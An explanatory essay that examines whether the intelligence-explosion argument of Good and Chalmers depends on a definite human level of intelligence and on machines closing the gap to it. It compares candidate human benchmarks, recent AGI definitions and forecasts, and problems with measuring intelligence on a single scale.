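# Does an intelligence explosion need a human benchmark and a closing gap?

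## The intelligence explosion and its two assumptions

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond human levels, driven by machines that build better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea around 1960, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued over it ever since. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI was already speeding up AI development, and that its engineers on average shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic added that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

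The popular argument for an intelligence explosion is roughly that machines are catching up with human intelligence and that, once they match it, rapid self-improvement will carry them past it. This argument assumes that "human intelligence" refers to a definite level and that machines are getting closer to it. Laying out the original argument in full makes it easier to see how much depends on each assumption.

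### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

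The passage leaves two steps unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the first in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than any person. It is a better designer than they are, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine they could design. Because people designed it, the machine itself is no more intelligent than that best machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The second step is repetition, which the philosopher Toby Ord makes explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026): the first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. This reasoning shows only that each machine could design a better one, so the sequence follows only if each machine does.

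Good defined the machine by comparison with "any man however clever", and the first step of the argument compares it with human designers. Good's earlier versions started from different machines. A 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, required only a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed to start with a machine whose latent intelligence matched a small lizard's. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, but a little extra money would then buy "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than it ever had. Within six years, Good's starting point had changed from a machine competent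 at design, to one with the potential of an infant genius, to one that surpassed every human mind.

### Chalmers's restatement

Chalmers turned the argument into explicit premises about three grades of machine.

| Grade | Definition | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | Equivalence: there will be AI before long |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after |
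| AI++ | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse | Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after |

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or a deliberate ban.

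Chalmers offered two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The extension premise depends on how the first AI is made. If its makers use a method they can easily improve, better versions will follow. Brain emulation is a doubtful case, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

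The amplification premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. The first AI+ exceeds its creator by some margin. If every machine that exceeds its own creator by that margin can build another that exceeds it by as much, enough repetitions lead to AI++. Chalmers identified the crucial assumption as a proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent successors. This thesis could fail. If a 10% increase in intelligence yielded only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed.

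Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the same dependence with a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it produces fewer. If the returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence are similarly below one, the result is what Yudkowsky called a "fizzle". Returns slightly above one gradually speed up economic growth, and only returns well above one lead to an explosion.

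The comparator, meaning the people who set the standard, changes between the equivalence premise and the extension premise. AI matches the average human, while AI+ has to beat the most intelligent one.

### Speed, intelligence and the shape of growth

Many discussions conflate the intelligence explosion with a speed explosion, in which machines think ever faster without necessarily thinking better. Chalmers traced the speed argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quoted a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems equivalent to humans take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

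Chalmers held that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could in principle each happen without the other, and stipulated that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gave reasons for distinguishing the two. If a simulated world and everyone in it speed up together, the inhabitants notice nothing. And in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, there is a perfect strategy, so more speed could not improve play beyond it. The novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's mental life, run at high speed, would produce a single human insight.

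Ord points out that in many recent models, the growing quantity is the computational efficiency of AI systems, which determines how much research labour a given stock of computers can supply. These models therefore describe an explosion of labour. Ord considers them a useful lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, but not models of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction about the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy staffed by emulated human brains. The economy in that model doubles in a matter of months, even though nobody in it is smarter than an existing person.

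"Explosion" also suggests a particular curve, and here writers differ more than their shared vocabulary implies. Ord sets out the equation that most of the literature uses:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of a system's capability, t is time, k is a positive constant, and r is how strongly present capability feeds back into further growth. Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1 (linear when r = 0), exponential when r equals 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1, which means A goes to infinity in a finite time.

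In linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, and in hyperbolic growth, doublings keep getting shorter. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives examples of exponential and hyperbolic growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

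Nobody need believe in the infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and obtained a date for infinite population of 13 November 2026. A month before that date, with world population still finite, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recalled the episode and then took up a hyperbolic model of AI research whose exponent, in Ord's notation, is 1.39. A system that starts out improving at a rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months then reaches infinity in about 17 months. Li and colleagues offer such dates as illustrations and not as forecasts, and they note that the model's originators read the infinity as the point at which the model breaks down. (In this part of the literature the letter r often stands for something else, the ratio between the returns to research effort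 and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The threshold is 1 on both definitions, but the numbers are not interchangeable.)

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, and shows that growth cannot run away to infinity if each step from one system to its successor takes at least some fixed minimum time. Good's argument does not establish which kind of growth would occur, and *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that he developed no explicit model of growth to infinity in finite time. Whether growth accelerates at all depends on returns. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, the economists Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive when the feedback loops in technology and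 the economy together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere are enough to produce a singularity within six years.

### The two assumptions

The growth equation has no term for human-level ability. Human ability becomes relevant when a modeller chooses the point from which the equation applies. In its simplest form, the equation assumes that AI supplies all the research labour, and Ord describes one model of this kind as starting from AI that can do research and development as well as a human. The wider argument relies on human ability more openly, through two assumptions.

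The *human-benchmark assumption* is that people and machines can be placed on the same scale of intelligence, and that a definite point or narrow band on that scale counts as the human level. Any given machine is then below, at or above that level.

The *closing-gap assumption* is that machines are below the human level and getting nearer to it. These are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. The assumption also presupposes the human-benchmark assumption, since there is no gap to close without a definite human level.

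Some authors acknowledge part of this. Chalmers said that the argument requires intelligence to exist and to be comparable between systems, though he also constructed a version that doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence. Thorstad observes that the most natural reading of Good assumes an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies coherently to machines. Thorstad notes that others dispute this concept, but grants it for the sake of argument and criticizes the growth claims instead. But the human-benchmark assumption requires more than a common scale. People and machines might share a scale on which people are spread so widely that no single point could reasonably be called the human level.

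### Trigger, yardstick and milestone

Authors use the human level for different purposes, often within a few pages. One purpose is to mark the *trigger*, the level of ability at which machines take over the work of improving machines. Below that level, machines improve only as fast as people can improve them. Good's trigger was a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person. Vinge likewise expected much faster progress once "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", while the speed explosion starts when machines merely equal people. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, doesn't define the trigger by a human level. It says the process can begin once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems.

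Human ability also serves as a measure of how far the explosion has gone. Hutter defined an intelligence explosion as rapidly increasing intelligence "far beyond human level", and Forethought describes capabilities rising "to well past human performance". Chalmers's definition of AI++ uses an explicit unit, the distance from a mouse to the most intelligent human. Two other advocates quoted by Thorstad, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, set their minimum target at a general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. In this use, the human level is the point from which the explosion is measured and need not cause anything.

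The *milestone* is the event that forecasters try to date and watch for. In the 1962 chapter, Good guessed 1978, and by 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. These forecasts don't all answer the same question, because they concern different levels of ability, from parity (the point at which a machine equals the chosen people at the chosen tasks) to superiority over everyone.

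Estimates of the remaining distance have varied just as widely. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop where one minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the human brain's raw power. Another minority thought those computers might be ten orders of magnitude short, and most participants expected hardware parity in ten to forty years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) still use human parity as a milestone. They give "AI-human cognitive parity" its own heading, then ask how much more research effort AI would contribute after it.

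The same argument can use "human-level AI" as a trigger, a yardstick and a milestone, but each use has different requirements. A trigger has to affect how machines improve, a yardstick has to make it meaningful to say how far a machine is from human level, and a milestone has to be recognisable when machines reach it. Whether an intelligence explosion needs a definite human level, or a shrinking distance to it, may therefore depend on which use is meant.

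## Which humans set the benchmark

People differ so much in ability that "human level" needs to specify which people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) raised this problem against Bostrom's 2002 claim that human-level AI "leads quickly to" AI above the human level. Walsh asked which human level machines have to exceed before runaway growth begins, since it could be some sort of average or the intelligence of "the smartest human ever". Walsh suggested that human intelligence is better described as a probability distribution than as a single point.

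In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) objects more generally to the common practice of explaining artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as "human-level intelligence". Majumdar calls the class "human" ill-defined, because people differ in culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools. There is also no standard set of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to combine the results and no fixed budget of resources. Majumdar proposes that any claim of general intelligence specify a family of tasks, the frequency of each kind of task, a measure of performance and a resource budget, and considers a claim without them undefined rather than false.

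Majumdar adds that even a representative human would not be general in any formal sense, since people are adapted to a narrow range of problems and fail at large-scale arithmetic that machines do easily. This second objection matters less for the intelligence explosion, because Good's argument requires a level of ability that machines can pass, and people can set such a level without excelling at everything.

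### The candidates

To equal the *average adult*, a machine must do as well as a typical person at the chosen tasks. The average adult scores close to zero at heart surgery or at translating Finnish into Korean, so a machine could beat the average at specialist work with very little skill. Most definitions therefore use tasks that ordinary adults can do. This benchmark suits a milestone, because testers can recruit a sample of adults and measure them. But the average adult can't design an AI system, and a machine that only equals the average adult may not be able to either, so the benchmark is a poor trigger for an intelligence explosion.

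Some older proposals replaced the average adult with a more specific person. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a "robot college student test", in which a machine must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a more demanding test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do.

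Chalmers defines AI+ as a machine more intelligent than the *best individual*, the most intelligent human. This requires an overall ranking of people, since the best chess player and the best physicist are unlikely to be the same person. Chalmers uses the best individual mainly as a yardstick, and defines AI++ by its distance from that person. But the top of a distribution is hard to measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind considered comparing machines with the highest scorer in a human sample, but preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

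Good's definition sets the benchmark at the *best expert in each field*. His ultraintelligent machine far surpasses "all the intellectual activities" of anyone, so it has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry. Chalmers's AI+ could be a weaker machine, if high overall intelligence can make up for losing to specialists. The expert benchmark suits a milestone for complete superiority over individuals, but it is too strict as a trigger for an intelligence explosion, because a machine doesn't have to write good poetry to design a better machine.

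A *research team* divides the work, and its members correct each other's mistakes. A machine that matches a team has to produce what the whole group produces in the same time. This comparator suits the trigger best, because teams design AI systems. In Good's argument, the first machine is a better designer than its designers. If the designers are a laboratory of a thousand people, a machine more intelligent than any one of them may still be a worse designer than the laboratory. An advocate can reply that software is easy to copy, so the laboratory could run a thousand copies of the machine. The argument then needs the copies to work well together. (Some recent milestones compare AI directly with AI researchers.)

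Finally, the benchmark could be *all of humanity*, in which case a machine would have to match everyone's combined abilities, including what people achieve through institutions. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* describes collective capacity as the foundation of human intelligence and "not an optional add-on". If so, an isolated individual is a poor sample of what human intelligence can do. Humanity as a whole is a natural benchmark for Good's prediction that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. It is too high a benchmark for the start of an intelligence explosion, since machines could take over AI research long before they matched all of humanity.

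Each of these comparators can be tested with or without tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole AI system with its built-in tools, and giving the people in the comparison at least the same tools. They note that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its ability to search.

### One machine and four comparators

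Suppose a machine and several people take four tests, each marked out of 100. All the scores are invented. The best individual is the person with the highest average, and the tools are a calculator, a search engine and a translation program.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Diagnosis | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 80 | 85 | 70 | 75 | 77.5 |
| Average adult, no tools | 25 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
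| Average adult with tools | 40 | 10 | 35 | 80 | 41.25 |
| Best individual | 95 | 90 | 45 | 50 | 70 |
| Best expert in each field | 98 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 95 |

The machine does better than the average adult without tools at everything and worse than the best experts at everything. No further testing would settle whether it is at human level, because the answer depends on which humans it is compared with. If the average adult is given ordinary tools, the machine no longer leads in translation.

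The comparison with the best individual also depends on how much each task counts. With equal weights the machine is ahead, by 77.5 to 70. If mathematics and programming count for 40% each and the other two tasks for 10% each, the best individual wins by 83.5 to 80.5. Majumdar's formula for general performance makes this dependence explicit:

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here Π is how well agent A performs task τ within resource budget B, and E is the average over tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. A different mix of tasks can reverse the ranking even if no agent's ability changes.

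The weights matter especially for the trigger. If designing AI depends mostly on mathematics and programming, this machine is a worse designer than the best individual despite its higher average. A forecaster who announced the trigger when the machine passed the best individual on the overall average would be too early.

### From the average human to the most intelligent

Chalmers measures AI against the average human and AI+ against the most intelligent human. This change of benchmark is acceptable if the argument for the extension premise accounts for the difference between those two levels of intelligence.

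Chalmers argued that the first AI will come from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve, and that such a method will by definition soon lead to AI+. But the definition implies only that the improved system will be more intelligent than the first AI. If the first AI is as intelligent as an average human, an improved version could be more intelligent than 60% of people and still fall far short of AI+.

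To reach AI+, the method has to keep working from the level of the average human performer up to that of the strongest. Chalmers thought it implausible that humans are at or near a limit of intelligence. His view supports the claim that machines can surpass the best human, but it doesn't show that they will do so soon after matching the average one. That depends on how far the best humans are above the average and how fast the method improves.

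### People who work with AI

The benchmark could also move because people change. Chalmers noted that drugs, surgery, implants or a more sophisticated environment could make people more intelligent. If the enhanced people still counted as human, then in one sense their intelligence would never exceed the human level. He therefore fixed the benchmark at "current human standards". He also stipulated that minds with nonbiological components count as artificial, including "technologically extended minds", whose thinking depends partly on devices outside the brain. A sufficiently intelligent system of this kind counts as AI+.

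A mathematician working with an AI model in 2026 might reason better, across all kinds of problems, than anyone could in 2010, when Chalmers wrote. Under his stipulation, the two together would count as an artificial system above the human benchmark, and so as an AI+. The benchmark itself would not rise. It is odd to count a person as part of an artificial system, but doing so fits Good's argument, in which a partnership that can design better machines than its designers could is enough to begin the sequence.

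Older tools are harder to classify. Researchers in 2010 already had search engines and spreadsheets, and if these were part of their thinking, a literal reading makes the researchers artificial too. The human benchmark would then be the unaided brain, which is not how people do science. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) avoided the difficulty by including the tools. Its "human baseline" was a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids then available in developed countries, fixed at that level even if people later became more capable. A machine's arrival at this level marked the start of what Bostrom called the takeoff, and a separate "civilization baseline" stood for the combined ability of humanity. (In AI testing, a human baseline is usually something else, the score that a sample of people actually obtained on a given test.)

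Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship far more code, so the choice between a fixed and a moving benchmark matters a lot. An engineer with AI tools is far above the human level of output if the benchmark was fixed before the increase, but if the benchmark moves, that engineer sets the human level and a machine has to outperform the engineer and the tools together. Under Chalmers's rule that extra speed is not extra intelligence, any part of the increase that comes only from working faster would not count as a gain in intelligence either.

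If the benchmark moves with AI and people may consult the machine being tested, they can copy its answers whenever those are better than their own. People who know when to copy will score at least as high as the machine, so the machine can match them but never beat them. A match still shows that the people have nothing left to add. This is close to what a trigger requires, since machines have taken over AI research once human help no longer improves it. A yardstick requires a fixed benchmark, because if the benchmark rose as AI made people more capable, the explosion would look smaller than it was.

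Observers can also move the standard by changing the tasks. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once machines acquire it. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Comparing machines with the humans of a fixed date doesn't prevent this, so a stable benchmark must also fix the tasks.

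### What recent definitions choose

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify which humans. The omission matters commercially because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft ties some of Microsoft's rights to when OpenAI reaches AGI. According to Scientific American, the two companies agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

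Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are more specific, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people collectively know, and distinguish human-level AI from economy-level AI, which would need specialised know-how. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for its precise reference class, but finds it unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

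Part of the composite problem remains, though. A machine scores 100% by passing all the tasks, which cover abilities that well-educated people *frequently* have. The definition doesn't guarantee that any one well-educated adult has all of them.

Burnell and colleagues propose a human baseline with a lower educational bar, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults take the same tests as the machine under the same conditions. Testers then calculate what percentage of the sample the machine outscores on each of ten cognitive faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. A machine below the median on even one faculty has a significant cognitive weakness. A machine above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the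 sample.

The middle standard is more demanding than "average adult" suggests, because it requires a machine to be average or better at everything, and most people are not. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer people are above it on all ten. If scores on different faculties were unrelated, the share would be one in 1,024. Mental abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is larger, though still a minority.

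DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who also worked on the framework, uses two human benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. To confirm that a machine has reached minimal AGI, he would test it on a broad suite of typical human tasks and then have teams of people spend months looking for weaknesses.

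Legg had earlier described AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this subtly redefined the term and dramatically moved the goalposts. Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, sets a standard closer to full AGI. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis wants human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test". The test, which very few people could pass, is whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

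Public claims are often less careful. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of its new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, concluded that AI had met some older definitions of AGI several years earlier and still failed others. He also reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Pocket calculators, for example, are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Choosing a human comparator therefore sets the level an AI must reach, but not how general it must be.

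### The claim that AI is already there

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They compare AI with individual humans. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where all four work, they reason that no individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so a machine doesn't have to either. Their first tier of evidence is adequate conversation, the second is gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading language models have met the first two, and that few humans meet the third.

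Using an individual as the benchmark sets a low bar in one respect, because a machine can meet it despite gaps in its abilities. The evidence in the second tier uses a much higher standard, since most individuals couldn't win an olympiad medal. Together, the benchmark and the evidence make a reasonable case that AI exceeds many people at many demanding tasks, but they don't show that it matches a typical person at everything typical people do, which Legg and Burnell and colleagues would require.

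In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that Chen and colleagues had redefined AGI. The term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, especially new ones, and they argued that strong results on curated tests don't establish this. Their objection is more about the choice of tasks than about which humans AI is compared with, and it still holds as a point about definitions. Their evidence now looks weaker. They described AI's mathematical successes as mostly a rapid recombination of existing techniques, but the AGI Society recounts that by September 2026 OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proposed proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it.

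In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects comparing people with language models. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. Vannacci replies that people built the models and know that they work by statistical prediction of text, which is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. Even if this is right about minds, it has little force against an intelligence explosion, because Chalmers defined intelligence in his argument entirely as behaviour and dispositions to behave. A machine that designs better machines can begin the sequence whether or not it understands what it is doing.

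The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question Chen and colleagues ask more than their answer, and notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". If the two terms imply different benchmarks, both sides could be right about the machines and disagree only about what to call them.

### Same comparator, different date

Forecasts that use the same human benchmark can still differ on when machines will reach it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones, both of which compared machines with human workers. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the dates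 were 2060 and 2164.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The survey team said they did not know what caused the gap, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*. To the extent that the two phrases describe the same event, they wrote, the gap "would seem to be a framing effect". If respondents followed the instructions, they did not simply confuse what machines can do with what society will let them do, because the tasks question told them to think of "feasibility, not adoption", as AI Impacts records.

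A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merged the answers to both questions and obtained a median of 2073. This is a reasonable way to average over wordings, but it doesn't show which event the respondents had in mind. These forecasts are now old, but the gap between them still matters because asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved the median by decades while the human benchmark stayed the same.

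### Vague terms with clear cases

A defender of the human benchmark can accept that it is vague and still apply it to clear cases. "Rich" has no exact threshold, and whether someone is rich depends on who they are compared with, but a billionaire is rich by any reasonable threshold. Similarly, a pocket calculator is below the human benchmark on any version that covers more than arithmetic, and a machine that beat the best expert in every field would be above every individual human. In the worked example, a machine that scored 99 on all four tests would beat every row of the table.

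Some parts of the argument don't need a precise human benchmark. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", yet he and other pioneers fully expected machines to pass it. Chalmers's conclusion concerns AI++, which is so far beyond the most intelligent human that it hardly matters whether the benchmark is that person or the average adult. He also wrote that if there is no sharp line between AI+ and lesser systems, the sequence can start from any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator.

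The defence is weaker for machines that are above some comparators and below others, as in the worked example. Calling such a machine "human-level" gives a forecaster little information, and how much this matters depends on how long machines stay in that position. If Legg is right that three to six years separate typical from exceptional human ability, the ambiguity is small compared with Chalmers's "soon after", which means within decades. But it is too large for a prediction that an explosion will begin within months of human-level AI. That prediction is too vague to check unless the forecaster specifies the comparator.

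## Whether humans and machines share one scale of intelligence

The human-benchmark assumption puts people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Choosing which people a machine has to match does not settle what that scale is, and some claims about an intelligence explosion rely on much stronger assumptions about it than others do.

### What a comparison requires

Calling one system more intelligent than another requires only an ordinal scale, which puts systems in order. If A ranks above B and B above C, A must also rank above C, but tests of different abilities don't guarantee this. Suppose three systems finish in the order A, B, C on a reasoning test, B, C, A on a language test, and C, A, B on a planning test. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three tests, so ranking by the majority of tests produces a circle. Weighted averages avoid the circle, but someone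 has to choose the weights.

A cardinal scale also gives the distances between systems. Calling one system "ten times more intelligent" than another requires a cardinal scale with a true zero. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10, because the zero is arbitrary.

The argument Chalmers set out uses ordinal, interval and ratio scales. AI+ only has to rank above the most intelligent human. AI++ has to be as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse, which compares two distances. The proportionality thesis concerns ratios, so it also needs a true zero, as do growth rates in their usual sense. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, where a rise from 1 to 2 units equals a rise from 2 to 3, from relative growth, where it equals a rise from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates in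 absolute terms but is steady in relative terms.

An exchange between Chalmers and the AI researcher Drew McDermott depended on this point, though neither put it that way. McDermott objected that improvements that shrink exponentially will reach a limit, and Chalmers answered that his induction stipulates a minimum improvement for every generation. But on an ordinal scale they have nothing to disagree about, because the same machines can be numbered in ways that make the improvements shrink (as on an invented scale that stops at 1), stay level or grow.

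| Generation | I | −log₂(1 − I) | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 4 | 16 |

All three scales rank the machines in the same order. On the scale that stops at 1, each improvement is half the size of the one before, as McDermott feared. On the logarithmic scale, every improvement is 1, which meets Chalmers's requirement. On the third scale, each improvement is twice the size of the one before.

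### The general factor in human test scores

The best evidence for a single scale comes from people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across almost all mental tests, and they summarise it with a general factor called g. The simplest model is:

x = λg + s

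Here x is a person's score on one test relative to the average, g is that person's level on the general factor, λ is how strongly the test depends on g, and s is the part of the score specific to that person and that test. In a varied set of tests, g typically accounts for somewhat under half of the differences between people's scores.

Critics of g mostly accept the correlations between test scores but dispute what causes them. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a large number of independent mental processes could produce the same pattern. If every test draws on many of these processes, any two tests will have some in common, and their scores will be correlated. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities strengthen each other during childhood, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn history. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould warned against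 treating a statistical summary as a thing inside the head. If Thomson or van der Maas is right, there is no single quantity an engineer could increase to raise a machine's g.

Even if g is a real property of human brains, it may not carry over to machines, because a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Human brains share a basic design, and differences in genes, health and schooling affect many abilities at once. A good mathematics score is therefore decent evidence that a person reads well. The same inference fails for a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic well but cannot read.

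Machines could still have a general factor of their own. Language models with similar designs differ mainly in size and training, so a model that is better at one task will probably be better at many others. But that factor would summarise differences among those models, and it need not weight each ability as g does among people.

IQ scores are also limited because they are based on rank. Modern test makers take a person's rank among people of the same age and convert it into a score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means roughly the top 2%, but an IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, where there is nobody to rank against. This limitation matters when IQ points are used to measure distance. Hanson argued in 2012 that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead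 to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points per decade, which gives 90 points in 300 years and reaches AI+ at best. His argument about timing is stronger than Hanson's, but he treats 90 points as a fixed distance even above the scores of nearly everyone who has ever taken the test.

### The sceptics' objections

Intelligence may not be one thing that a single scale could measure. In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, the computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom (2023) cites 71 definitions of intelligence collected by Legg and concludes that they don't all concern the same thing. He separates three levels. *Immediate intelligence* is choosing the best action here and now. *Cumulative intelligence* adds learning over a lifetime, and *full-spectrum intelligence* adds much else that people have, including self-awareness, language, collaboration and education.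 Rosenbloom notes that most machine learning finishes before the system starts work, and so only approximates lifelong learning. A model of this kind could rank above a person on immediate intelligence and below that person on cumulative intelligence.

Similar doubts appeared in a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, which drew 26 commentaries. Thorstad names three of the commentators, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, among critics who question the concept of general intelligence or its application to machines. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers describes Heylighen as worried that AI will leave out embodiment, and Nunn as worried about culture. (The argument of Prinz's that he answers is a different one, that people probably live in a simulation whose makers would destroy them before they reached AI++.)

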